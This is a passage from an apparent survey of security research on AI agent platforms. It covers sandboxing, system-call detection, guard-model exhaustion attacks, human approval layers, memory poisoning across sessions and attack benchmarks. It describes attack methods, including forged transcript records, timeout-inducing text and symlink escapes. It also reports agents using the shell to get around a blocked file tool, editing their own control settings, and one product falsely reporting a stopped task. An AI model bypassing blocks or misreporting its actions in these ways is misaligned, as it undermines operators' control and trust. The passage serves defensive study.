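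A container can also give a guarantee that does not depend on the model's behaviour. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of self-spreading attacks on OpenClaw, tested the setting that confines tool runs to a container. It reports that with the setting on, file writes never reach the host, and changes to the agent's standing instructions vanish when the session ends. Changes the user wanted are lost too. The setting is part of OpenClaw, so operators of other platforms need an equivalent from their developers.

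Tool gateways can reduce an agent's reach by showing it fewer tools. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven gateways on 524 tasks. Some gateways put every available tool's description in the model's input, while others let the model search for the tools it needs. Indirect attacks succeeded substantially less often with the gateways that used search. The difference came almost entirely from attacks through malicious tools, probably because a description the model never loads cannot mislead it. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.1, the two kinds of gateway became equally good at harmless tasks, but the difference in security remained.

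Researchers have studied controls on outgoing network traffic less, even though a firewall is among the easiest protections to install. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only one paper under this category. The system in that paper restricts incoming messages from other agents to a fixed format and limits the detail in outgoing messages to what the task needs. In hundreds of simulated attacks, it reduced the attackers' success rate while the agents maintained their task performance.

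An ordinary firewall cannot enforce rules about the content of traffic, because the traffic it receives is encrypted. *ShieldNet* (2026) describes a guard that decrypts the traffic in a proxy and examines the network activity behind each tool call. Some client programs can bypass such a proxy by using a newer connection protocol, so its designers force the traffic back to an older protocol and through the proxy. Even when the proxy can read the content, the operator still has to decide what may leave, as in the mediator's payload check.

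Limits on what an agent can reach matter even if the platform has a good guard of its own. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) audited twelve agent tools for security testing and found that a platform's checks on the model's decisions miss what the worker process then does.

### Records from the operating system

The operating system can supply evidence about that worker process. Whenever a program opens a file, starts another program or uses the network, it makes a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded these calls in 4,047 agent sessions and compared them with the agent's own records of the conversation and the available tools. They trained or prompted ten detectors to recognise malicious sessions from one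 kind of record or both.

The scores below are averages over the ten detectors. A score is the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious session above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Type of attack | Agent's own records | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret leaked through a log file | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Tampering with an audit log | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
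| Direct reading of credentials | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Instructions planted in retrieved documents | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulation of the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

When a tool secretly copies a password into a log file, the conversation doesn't show it, but the kernel records the read and the write. An instruction planted in a retrieved document changes the agent's text but may leave no unusual system call. Adding system calls to the agent's own records improved the average score for all 12 types of attack in the study, although the audit-log figure is based on only 11 malicious sessions.

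The detectors also worked, though less well, on attack families absent from their training. The best detector in that test used only system calls and scored 0.922. The standard rules of Falco, a widely used server monitor, scored 0.572. Simply installing an existing server monitor is therefore likely to help little.

The scores probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. King and colleagues counted a session as malicious only if the recorded evidence contained a sign of the attack's effect. When they also counted sessions in which the malicious component was present but never used, the scores fell by 0.08 to 0.18. All the detectors examined sessions after they had ended, so they could not have stopped an attack. Some attacks, including those that manipulate only the content of tool results, leave no trace in either kind of record. The stranger's false claim about a new address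 is close to this case, because the platform would read an email, write a memory file and later contact the mail service, as it normally does.

The recording method also needs a separate container for each session, with the sensor attached to the first process before the agent starts. Otherwise it is unclear which system calls belong to which session. King and colleagues exclude three kinds of deployment on these grounds:

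- agents that run as ordinary processes on a shared machine without a wrapper
- long-running background agents that started before the sensor
- agents built into code editors or desktop applications

Many personal agents fit this list. OpenClaw's always-on Gateway process would need a restart inside a container, and several conversations could still share that process. A sensor around the whole container would record file writes but not which conversation caused them. The platform could record which conversation caused each write.

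### Exhausting the guard

Operators who want a control that takes context into account often use a second language model, which reads the conversation and the proposed action before allowing it. An attacker can slow this guard model down instead of trying to fool it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, wrote text that causes the guard to produce extremely long analyses. The attacker only has to place this text where the agent will read it. Across eight models, the guard produced 13 to 63 times as much text as usual, and in complete agent systems a single check took up to 148 times as long.

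A time limit does not solve the problem, because the operator still has to decide what happens when the time runs out. Zhou and colleagues tested both choices with an agent that carried out ten tasks in a web shop:

| Condition | Tasks completed | Average time per check | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 seconds | 0 |
| Attack, 30-second limit, then allow | 6 of 10 | 22.3 seconds | 17 |
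| Attack, 30-second limit, then block | 3 of 10 | 57.5 seconds | 34 |

When the system allowed actions after a timeout, the agent completed a checkout and submitted a payment without a review. Task success rose above normal because the guard had been blocking some legitimate actions. When the system blocked actions after a timeout, it stopped 34 of 55 actions, and the agent became much less useful. In a test where four worker agents shared one guard, a single poisoned task occupied the guard for more than 12 minutes, and the other agents waited about two minutes for their turn.

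A classifier trained to spot prompt injection gave the planted text a near-zero score, presumably because it reads like a safety analysis. Zhou and colleagues argue that a more capable guard would make the problem worse by following the planted structure more faithfully, but their figures are mixed. In the web-shop setting, GPT-4o-mini slowed 28-fold, while DeepSeek-R1, built for longer reasoning, slowed only sevenfold. Several of the tested models are old, so current ones may behave differently. Whichever model it uses, every guard with a time limit needs a default action for when time runs out.

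A guard model can also reach its output limit on its own. In the SafeAgents runs, the judge model was limited to 256 tokens (pieces of text) and gave no readable verdict in 12 of 18 cases. SafeAgents still blocked those 12 actions because it treats an unreadable answer as a refusal. When Singh and Srinivasa replayed the same cases with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the judge blocked all 18 actions. Checking a fixed list of addresses involves no analysis that could run long, which is a reason to use simple rules where they suffice and the guard model for the rest.

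### Human approval

A check that times out could also wait for a person. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) added an approval layer to OpenClaw between the model's tool call and its execution. The layer allows commands on a safe list, compares the rest with known attack patterns, evaluates their purpose and holds risky ones until a person approves them. If nobody answers in time, it refuses them. The researchers tested six models on 47 attack scenarios, with and without the layer.

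| Model | Attacks stopped without the layer | Attacks stopped with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% |

In the best result, 43 of the 47 attack scenarios (91.5%) were stopped, most of them because the model itself refused. The choice of model mattered far more than the approval layer, which stopped only one additional attack for DeepSeek V3.2. Approval helps only if something first flags a command as risky enough to hold. The layer also checks each call separately, so an attack split into harmless-looking steps may never reach a person.

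Attempts to leave the folder that the agent is supposed to stay in were among the hardest attacks to stop. The researchers call these sandbox escapes, although the "sandbox" is only that folder, not a container. The models stopped an average of 17% of these attempts, and even the best stopped only one of the three scenarios, or 33%. One scenario used a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. The tool call names a file inside the folder, and its real location appears only when the operating system follows the link, so a person reading the request can't see where it leads any more than a pattern matcher can.

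An ordinary container can handle this case because it acts on the resolved path. In Singh and Srinivasa's follow-up, the guard on its own allowed writes to protected files through such aliases, while the sandbox's read-only setting blocked them. Shan and colleagues also recommend containers or virtual machines for OpenClaw.

They leave tests with real operators to future work, so their percentages are weak evidence of how well people make these decisions. They also ran only attacks, so the results don't show how often the layer would interrupt harmless work. That matters because a person who gets dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

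Approving an action is not enough if the action can change afterwards. Jing's first version tied each approval to a description of the action, so an attacker could replace the approved script before it ran. Another version let attackers reuse some old approvals, and it blocked only 77.8% of those attempts in the benchmark. Both weaknesses disappeared once each approval covered the exact bytes of the script and expired after one use. The component that runs the script has to enforce both rules, and for a platform's built-in tools that component is the platform.

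## Audits and tests of single mechanisms

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses operating-system textbooks to list the checks an auditor looks for in a platform. A list based on known attacks would leave out protections whose absence no known attack has exploited. An operating system shares a computer's files, processes, memory and network connections among programs, and its designers assume that any of those programs may be hostile. Coding agents now do much of the same work. They read and write files, start processes and sub-agents, load add-ons, and save and resume sessions. They acquired these functions in about three years, without most of the protections that operating systems developed over five decades.

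The title refers to ring 0, a processor's most privileged level. An agent works at the equivalent level by default, because whatever the model requests runs with the user's full rights.

### A checklist of 116 mechanisms

The checklist has 116 mechanisms in 19 groups, such as files, scheduling, networking and identity. For each mechanism, the researchers looked for a counterpart in five agent systems (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and AutoGPT). They read the products' documentation, the source code where it was open, and research from 2022 to 2026. They treated the model as the processor and audited only the software around it.

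| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | It works essentially as in an operating system, so existing defences carry over | 11 | Reading a file |
| Degraded | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another path avoids | 26 | A path check in the file tool that a shell command avoids |
| Missing | The researchers found no counterpart | 65 | A memory limit for each task |
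| Mutated | It exists but behaves differently, so the usual reasoning fails | 14 | Resuming a session, which restores its text but not its running state |

Nine mechanisms carry the label "novel", meaning the problem has no equivalent in operating systems. One is token use, which consumes computing power and costs money. Each of the nine also has another verdict, so it is already counted in the total of 116.

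Li and colleagues used Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor to distinguish isomorphic mechanisms from degraded ones. A rule that exists only as an instruction to the model fails all three. They consider "degraded" the most dangerous verdict because the system appears protected. Of the 11 isomorphic mechanisms, only four are protections: hooks, separate memory areas for processes, virtual machines and sandboxes. All four act at the boundary between the agent and its host computer.

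The evidence behind the verdicts is uneven. Experiments cover 25 mechanisms, and published measurements, attacks or product documents cover ten, including three of those 25. The other 84 verdicts rest on the researchers' own analysis of documentation and design. "Missing" therefore means they found no counterpart, and a single enforced check in the code could overturn a "degraded" verdict.

The total of 65 is also a poor measure of danger, because a missing debugger counts as much as a missing privilege boundary. The host can make up for some of the gaps. For example, an operator can cap the memory and number of processes for a whole container, but the map still lists these limits as missing because nothing inside the agent applies them to individual tasks.

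### How the experiments worked

Documentation can describe a restriction on file access without showing whether code or an instruction in the prompt enforces it. Li and colleagues therefore ran thirteen experiments on three command-line coding agents: Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0. Each run started in a fresh container without internet access. The agents ran headless, meaning that they received the task on the command line and had no person present to answer questions. The researchers tested a default mode, a mode for making edits, and a bypass mode without the usual restrictions.

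In scripted runs, a fixed program replaced the model and issued the product's own tool calls, which shows whether the platform blocks an action regardless of the model. In other runs, a real model decided what to do, usually in five runs per condition. All three products used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, which makes them easier to compare, but the results do not describe Claude Code running on one of Anthropic's models. Five identical results out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, so the researchers report only that they saw no exception.

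Each run was judged by the files and processes left in the container, because a tool's own report could be wrong. One tool printed "deleted" for a command that the product had refused. In another test, two agents tried to fetch a page with a tool that blocks internal addresses. No content arrived, so a search for leftover data found nothing, which at first looked like a pass.

The products differed on several points:

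| Point tested | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool blocks writes outside the project folder in bypass mode | No | No | Yes |
| Shell command can write there in bypass mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Built-in web tool checks for internal addresses | Yes | Has no such tool | Yes |
| Shell command can reach an internal address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Built-in write tool rejects an edit based on an outdated copy | Yes | No | No |
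| Resuming a session loads a forged record as a user message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping a background task ends its process | No | Yes | Has no stop tool |
| Sub-agent can forge the label naming the sender of its report | No | Yes | No |

### Where the platform enforces a boundary

Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even in bypass mode, and also blocked attempts that used indirect paths or symbolic links. But the agent could also write files through a shell. When the real model was given a task that required a file outside the folder, it used the shell to write the file in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. The model did this to complete the task, without any instructions from an attacker.

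Li and colleagues conclude that these products enforce boundaries within single tools, not across the whole process. But their evidence for the shell comes from bypass mode. In the other two modes, Codex CLI's kernel sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt held, so the conclusion applies best to Gemini CLI's path check and to agents run in bypass mode. An operator can close this gap by giving the container no write access outside the project, as the read-only files in Singh and Srinivasa's sandbox showed.

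Network access followed the same pattern. The built-in web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked whether an address belonged to the internal network, but a shell command reached an internal host in all three products. When the real model chose the actions, Codex CLI's agent reached the host in five of five runs and Gemini CLI's in one of five, while Claude Code's never tried. All three products used the same model, so the difference probably came from their standing instructions, tools or tool descriptions. A firewall outside the container would also cover the shell.

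In bypass mode, all three agents also wrote to their own settings files, which hold some of their controls. Gemini CLI's agent did so in edits mode too. The experiment did not show whether the products would apply the changes.

Claude Code and Codex CLI can use a second model, the guard model, to approve actions. The researchers replaced the guard model's answer with five kinds of failure, including an empty reply, a dropped connection and 100 seconds of silence. Both products blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries. Blocking the action is the safer of the two timeout settings Zhou and colleagues tested.

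The guards rarely blocked harmless actions. Codex CLI's guard approved all 30, and Claude Code's guard approved 14 of the 15 it received. Claude Code's guard classified the other, an action on a test file, as irreversible destruction and refused it with a message that the agent could try another tool. Checking one action took between 30,000 and 180,000 input tokens in Claude Code and about 6,000 in Codex CLI.

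Both guards receive the text of the action, which the agent writes. Codex CLI's guard also receives tool output and the agent's justification, and Codex CLI stores the verdict in a file that the agent can change. The experiment did not test whether either guard could be made to approve something harmful, so it shows possible ways to manipulate the guards but not how well they work.

### Who writes the state an agent relies on later

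All three products load notes from memory files into the next session. A note in the user-level file loads in every project, including those unrelated to the one where the agent wrote it. Deleting the file leaves a copy of the text in the session transcript. Web pages fetched through the shell also stayed in the transcript after the task in all 15 runs.

These products use the saved transcript to resume a session. Li and colleagues added a forged record to saved transcripts, with harmless text in the product's own format. On resuming, every product loaded the record into the model's input as a message from the user, in all eight runs per product. Records in the wrong format had no effect in any of six runs per product, so the products check a record's format but not its origin. The researchers used the wrong format in their first attempt, and if they had stopped there, they would have reported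 a protection that did not exist.

Forging such a record requires write access to the user's files, so the researchers do not class it as an exploit. But the agent itself may have that access. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts. Gemini CLI blocked the attempt, but only because an unrelated filter rejected the form of the command. An agent that follows instructions in a stranger's text might therefore leave a message for its next session that looks like the user's, although the experiments did not test this whole chain. A model proxy could not recognise such a message by its position in the input, because it would be where the user's messages normally appear.

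An operator could take a checksum of the transcript when a session ends and compare it before the next one starts. This would reveal changes made between sessions but not changes the agent made during a session, because the platform legitimately writes to the same file then. For the operator to tell the agent's changes from the platform's, the platform would have to sign its records with a key the agent cannot read, or send them to a store the agent cannot edit.

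None of the products restored a session's permission mode when resuming it, so a session that had run in bypass mode did not silently regain those rights. A scheduled task did persist in Claude Code, but it did not run during the 200 seconds that the researchers waited in headless mode.

The clock test shows why experiments are a useful check on analysis. Operating systems keep a clock that ordinary programs cannot set, but an agent receives the date as text. The researchers inferred that any text could mislead an agent about the time, for instance about whether an expired certificate was still valid. A false date in a note had no effect in 30 runs, because the agents got the date from the computer. But when a tool returned a false time, they accepted it in all 15 runs. The danger is real but narrower than the analysis had suggested, and it is greater for an agent that has no shell to check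 the time.

### What tasks and sub-agents inherit

An agent could delegate work to a sub-agent with fewer rights. For example, it could have a sub-agent that cannot write files summarise a stranger's document. None of the three products narrowed sub-agents' rights by default in this test. In all 45 runs, across three permission modes, the sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could. Operators can narrow a sub-agent's rights in OpenClaw with the per-agent tool rules used for OpenClaw's mail-reading agent.

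When a sub-agent finishes, the platform passes its report to the parent agent with a label naming the sender. The researchers had the sub-agent write a false label in its report. Claude Code rewrote the false label, and Gemini CLI wrapped the whole report in a format that separated the false label from the real one. In Codex CLI, the false label looked the same as a real one. The researchers examined only the label, so they cannot say how often a false one changes what the parent does.

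Stopping a task also proved unreliable. In all five runs, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task and removed it from its list, but the process kept running. The task's identifier referred to a wrapper around the command, not the command's own process. Codex CLI stopped tasks precisely, while Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool to stop them. For someone responding to an attack, a false report of success is worse than having no stop tool, because it gives them a reason to stop looking for the process. Shutting down the container ends the process in either case, but also ends every other task inside.

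Processes running as the same user could read one another's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and access keys. When asked to read such a secret, the model printed it in all five runs under Codex CLI and in four of five under Claude Code. Under Gemini CLI, the model itself masked the secret every time, but Gemini CLI had no mechanism to enforce this.

### From a missing check to a successful attack

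The test of simultaneous edits shows most clearly why the map should not be read as a list of successful attacks. If someone changes a file after the agent has read it, the agent may overwrite the change with its older version. Only Claude Code's built-in write tool checks for this. Yet in all 99 valid runs with the real model, the other person's edit survived because the model reread the file or only added to it.

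An attacker might still find a way to prevent that second reading. An audit of mechanisms can show that nothing in the code stops a forged record from reaching the model, but it cannot estimate how often an attack would succeed, and Li and colleagues report no attack success rates. Success depends on how often an attacker can plant such a record and how often the model then follows it, which vary with the attacker's access, the model and the task. Two platforms with the same gaps could therefore have very different rates of harm, and a new model could change those rates even if the platforms stayed the same.

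The experiments matched the earlier analysis for 16 of the 25 mechanisms tested and gave a more precise description of seven. They changed the verdict on the other two from missing to degraded, because the products did provide task identifiers and sender labels, though weak ones. The count of 65 already includes these changes. If the 84 untested verdicts changed at the same rate of 8%, about seven would change, and Li and colleagues calculate that at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing. But the researchers chose to test mechanisms whose status was unclear from documentation, so the error rate among the rest could be higher or lower.

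### Grading the defences

Li and colleagues also graded common defences against the reference-monitor requirements. They counted a defence as verifiable only if someone could check its policy in advance.

| Defence | Cannot be bypassed | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt; marking outside text for the model | No | No | No |
| Training the model to rank instructions or to separate them from data | Partly | No | No |
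| Hooks on tool calls; limits on which tools the agent may use | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Tracking the flow of information; keeping untrusted text in a separate model | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Monitoring that predicts violations | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rules in a constraint language; formal policy enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox on the host | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rules in the prompt fail because a stranger's text can override them, and training the model only makes an override less likely. Every defence in the table that meets the first two requirements works outside the model, though not always outside the platform.

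These grades describe a mechanism at its best, and a particular installation may fall short of them. A hook is impossible to bypass only if it covers every way to produce the same effect, and according to the map, an equivalent command can evade hooks and permission rules. A hook is tamper-proof only if the agent cannot edit the settings that switch it on. The experiments on shell access and settings files show that neither condition holds automatically.

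The host sandbox receives the best grade in the audit, but sandboxing changes none of the verdicts about protection inside the agent. This is partly because the audit counts a container as a separate mechanism at the boundary. A sandbox can still limit the harm from a missing check, but not when a forged user message leads the agent to misuse something it needs for its work.

### What Li and colleagues would build first

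The priority list begins with *transactional state*, the ability to treat several steps as one unit that either completes or leaves no trace. An agent that changes three files, sends an email and then fails has no defined way to undo those steps. Restoring a saved copy of the container would reverse the file changes but not the email. Li and colleagues ask for a record of each step before it runs, a way to undo the reversible steps, a definition of rollback for effects that have already left the sandbox, and a check that repairs a damaged memory store.

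They give the same priority to an audit log that the agent cannot write to. It should record every tool call and link each action to the input that caused it. Operators can build part of this now from the logs of a model proxy and a tool gateway, but the platform has to supply the links between actions and inputs.

Three items have middle priority:

- *Quotas* would limit files, memory, network traffic, the depth of sub-agents and spending on tokens. A container can impose some of these limits on the whole agent, and a model proxy can stop it at a total token budget. Limits for each task require the platform to say which task a request belongs to.
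- A *privilege boundary* would prevent tool results and file contents from authorising an action by themselves. It would also reduce the rights that an agent has by default.
- *Checked state* would give notes and fetched pages a recorded origin and a limited life. On resuming a session, the platform would verify the records it loads and ask again about scheduled tasks.

The lowest group contains narrower fixes, including sender labels that cannot be faked in a report, a trusted clock, signed skills, locks for agents that work in parallel, and network rules that cover the whole process.

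Li and colleagues say they ordered the problems by the number of missing or mutated mechanisms each one covers, but their own counts do not support that order. The two top problems together cover 12 gaps, the middle group covers 40 and the lowest group covers 33, with 20 gaps outside the list. The order therefore seems to rest on a judgement about importance. That judgement is reasonable for the log, because investigators and other controls need a reliable record. An operator worried mainly about false notes in memory might still start with the recorded origins in the middle group.

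### Twelve defences against ten properties

Researchers have also audited defences that others have proposed. In *Clawed and Dangerous* (March 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and checked twelve representative defences against ten properties they think a production platform needs. Their table counts a defence as addressing a property even if it does so only in part.

| Property | Defences that address it |
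|---|---|
| Control over tool use | 11 of 12 |
| Separation of untrusted input | 6 of 12 |
| Expressive policies | 6 of 12 |
| Support for audits | 4 of 12 |
| Compatibility with existing systems | 4 of 12 |
| Containment while running | 2 of 12 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 of 12 |
| Recovery after an attack | 2 of 12 |
| Provenance of add-ons | 1 of 12 |
| Integrity of memory | 0 of 12 |

Eleven of the twelve defences act when the agent is about to use a tool, although three of them only partly control tool use. In the weekly report example, the stranger's claim is by then already an ordinary note in memory, and none of the twelve protects memory.

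This matrix and the operating-system map differ on where defences are concentrated. Li and colleagues find most of them in isolation and in checks on add-ons, while Chen and colleagues count two defences in isolation and one in add-on checks. The choice of systems explains much of the difference, because the twelve are mostly research designs that inspect plans or tool calls, and none is an ordinary container sandbox. Both audits find persistent state poorly protected. In the map, six of the eight mechanisms for protecting it are missing.

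The zero for memory applies only to the twelve chosen defences. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, April 2026) describes two designs that the matrix omits. SSGM rejects updates that violate fixed rules about how memory may change. A-MemGuard accepts a new memory only if several sources agree. Chu reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95% of attacks and reduces throughput by about 15%, but requires more than half of the sources to be honest. Agreement between sources may work for facts that many documents contain, but it is a poor test for a colleague's new address, which might appear only in a single genuine email.

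Chen and colleagues also examined ten benchmarks. None measured how completely a platform records the origin of its actions and memories, how quickly an operator can withdraw a compromised permission, or how long recovery takes. Developers therefore have no common score for tracking improvement in these properties.

### Attacks that take weeks

Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of the agent they concern and by how long after being planted an attack causes harm. The first three time categories cover attacks that take effect within one model call, later in the same session, or in another session. The fourth covers gradual drift in an agent's behaviour and dormant triggers hidden in a model's weights.

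Chu's example of an attack across sessions resembles the weekly report example. A customer attaches a document to a support ticket, and the agent stores a false refund rule from the document. Six weeks later, the agent retrieves the rule while handling another request and approves a fraudulent payment. Again, neither session contains evidence of the whole attack.

Chu's grid has 28 cells, covering seven parts of the agent and four time categories, and seven of the cells contain no defence. Chu reports known attacks in three of those seven, but this count is probably too low, because the survey's discussion places several papers on backdoors in model weights in another of the seven. Chu did all the sorting alone and warns that individual counts may be off by one, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single cell.

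The survey also includes a proof that a defence which reads only one part of the agent cannot detect an attack confined to another, which is the extreme case of the earlier limit on errors. Real attacks are seldom confined to one part. The false refund rule, for example, passes through a document and the model's input before it reaches memory, and a filter could in principle catch it at either point.

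Chu found that none of the ten security benchmarks in the survey tested attacks across sessions, drift or dormant triggers, so nobody could compare how well defences worked against them. Chen and colleagues had given one of the ten, Agent Security Bench, partial credit for its memory-poisoning scenarios, but noted that it does not measure whether the effect persists into later sessions.

Later work has superseded the finding for attacks across sessions. In May, *Hidden in Memory* (2026) demonstrated delayed attacks on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models, in which outside text led an assistant to store a false memory that could affect later conversations. Defensive instructions in the prompt worked inconsistently. In June, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) introduced a benchmark that separately measures whether an agent stores poisoned text and whether it later retrieves it, and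 applied it to two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. The distinction matters to defenders because controls on storing and retrieving text would be in different parts of the platform.

*MemoryDojo* (November 2026) follows an agent through a long series of sessions. Poison enters through a single tool result, and the agent then continues with tasks from four areas that share one memory. Some series include long harmless conversations to test whether the poison still affects the agent once the memory has filled with other material. These three works concern text that an agent stores in its memory, so the other part of Chu's finding, about gradual drift and dormant triggers in model weights, remains as it was in April.

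## Attack benchmarks run on whole platforms

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often attacks succeed on three platforms, each run as a user would install it. Audits find missing checks but do not measure this. The researchers ran the 406 tasks in their benchmark, SafeClawArena, with five models on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw. NemoClaw is NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw in a sandbox, and SeClaw is a slimmed-down variant of OpenClaw with added defences.

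### Why the platform has to be real

Most earlier benchmarks connected a real model to a Python program that the researchers had written. This setup can show how a model reacts to a poisoned email, but it cannot reveal faults in a platform's plugin loader or scheduler, because the program contains neither. If the program has a memory store, the results apply to that store and not to the one in the platform people use.

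For each task, Niu and colleagues started the actual platform in a fresh container, with its own skill loader, plugin loader and memory. They simulated only Google Workspace, using a command-line tool that imitates 16 Google services and records every call. A password sent by email therefore leaves a record but never reaches a real server.

Results from the two types of benchmark can differ widely. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of the older type, and attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. On the paper's own benchmark, attempts to plant instructions in OpenClaw's stored files succeeded 64.7% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 62.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both the attacks and the software differ between the benchmarks, so the gap cannot be attributed to the platform alone. It does show that a very low attack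 success rate on an older benchmark is a poor guide to how the same model will fare on a real platform.

### Four surfaces and nine output channels

| Surface | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on supply chain | 100 | A skill's setup instructions lead the agent to collect the project's passwords |
| Persistent state | 60 | Text in an email becomes a saved note that changes the agent's behaviour in a later session |
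| Data crossing boundaries | 146 | A password that the agent read for one task appears in a document it writes for another |
| Injected instructions | 100 | A note in a document reverses the decision that the agent reports to the user |

The researchers planted fake credentials in the agent's files, each containing a unique random string. A program searched for those strings in nine output channels: the agent's reply, outgoing messages, calls to the simulated Google services, memory, the platform's log, its configuration, other files, messages to outside programs, and the output of scheduled jobs. A match proves a leak without anyone interpreting the text, but the search would miss encoded copies like those in Singh and Srinivasa's experiment.

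To test persistent state, the evaluation checks whether a planted instruction survives a restart and affects a later conversation. For injected instructions, it compares the agent's action with the user's request. These checks are needed because passwords alone cannot reveal every kind of harm.

"Attack success" is a slightly misleading name for the result because, judging by their descriptions, about 100 of the 406 tasks contain no attacker's text. In one group, an honest user asks to see everything in the project's configuration, and the agent fails if it displays the passwords. Such tasks measure careless handling of secrets. The benchmark also has no separate set of harmless tasks, so it cannot be used to measure how much useful work a defence prevents.

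### Results on the three platforms

These are the overall attack success rates:

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |
| Average | 53.5% | 51.7% | 34.9% |

NemoClaw runs OpenClaw's Gateway process and the program that executes tools as separate operating system users. This makes it harder for one to interfere with the other, but it lowered the average by only 1.8 percentage points. The separation does not check individual operations, so it does not stop an agent from putting a password in its reply or in a permitted call to a Google service.

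SeClaw did much better than OpenClaw on average. Its advantage was largest on add-on attacks, where the average rate was 24.8%, compared with 68.0% on OpenClaw. On the other three surfaces, the difference was only 9 to 12 points.

Malicious plugins succeeded in every task on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, with all five models. The plugins run when the platform starts and copy credentials before the model receives any text, so neither a more careful model nor a model proxy can prevent the copying. The same attacks never succeeded on SeClaw, because it does not load plugins bundled with skills. The benchmark counts the copying as the harm. A firewall might still keep the copied credentials from leaving the machine, unless the agent later sends them through a service it is allowed to use.

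### How much of SeClaw's lead comes from missing features

The 20 plugin tasks cannot succeed on SeClaw. Six of the ten tasks that tamper with the platform's configuration cannot succeed either, because SeClaw lacks the settings they try to change. Excluding these 26 tasks for both platforms reduces SeClaw's average lead from 18.6 points to between 13 and 15.

The effect is clearer for individual models. This table leaves out only the plugin tasks and counts successful attacks among the other 386:

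| Model | OpenClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 253 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 263 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 217 | 212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 184 | 202 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69 | 85 |

SeClaw greatly reduced successful attacks on the two OpenAI models, even without counting the plugin tasks. It made almost no difference for Gemini 3 Flash and increased successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. An operator who chose SeClaw for its average score could therefore gain very little, depending on the model.

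Removing a dangerous feature is a sound defence for people who do not need it. But SeClaw's users lose the plugins that come with skills, so Niu and colleagues attribute part of its advantage to trading usefulness for security. A platform could instead keep the loader and limit what each plugin can access, but it would have to change how it runs plugins.

### Defences that changed little

Niu and colleagues also compared OpenClaw and SeClaw on the attacks that each of SeClaw's defences should stop:

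| Defence in SeClaw | Attacks it should stop | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning the code in skills | Malicious plugins and scripts | −66 points |
| Limiting each skill's files and tools | Malicious instructions in skills | −28 points |
| Separating the context of different tasks | Secrets carried from one task or agent to another | −14 points |
| Searching outputs for credentials | All leaks across boundaries | −12 points |
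| Tracing actions to the user's request | All injected instructions | −9 points |
| Filtering input with a guard model | Three of the five kinds of injected instruction | −6 points |
| Checking the integrity of memory | Three of the four kinds of attack on persistent state | −1 point |

The researchers did not switch the defences on and off one at a time, so other differences between the platforms also affect these figures. The first figure mostly reflects the missing plugin loader. SeClaw also receives tasks through a different interface and clears the conversation between tasks.

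The memory defence audits the memory files and keeps copies that the user can restore. Niu and colleagues do not explain why it achieved so little. A likely reason is that the platform itself saves many of the bad notes, as in the weekly report example, so an integrity check finds nothing wrong. Restoring an old copy helps only after someone has noticed the problem. SeClaw's defence does not appear to record where a note came from.

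The guard model's six points are less surprising, because a planted instruction can look like ordinary content.

All three platforms lacked three defences on Niu and colleagues' list: signatures on skills, a lock on the configuration file, and a vault that keeps real credentials out of the model's input. An operator can often make the configuration file read-only from outside the platform. A vault usually has to be built into the platform, which would replace a reference with the real password only when a tool needs it.

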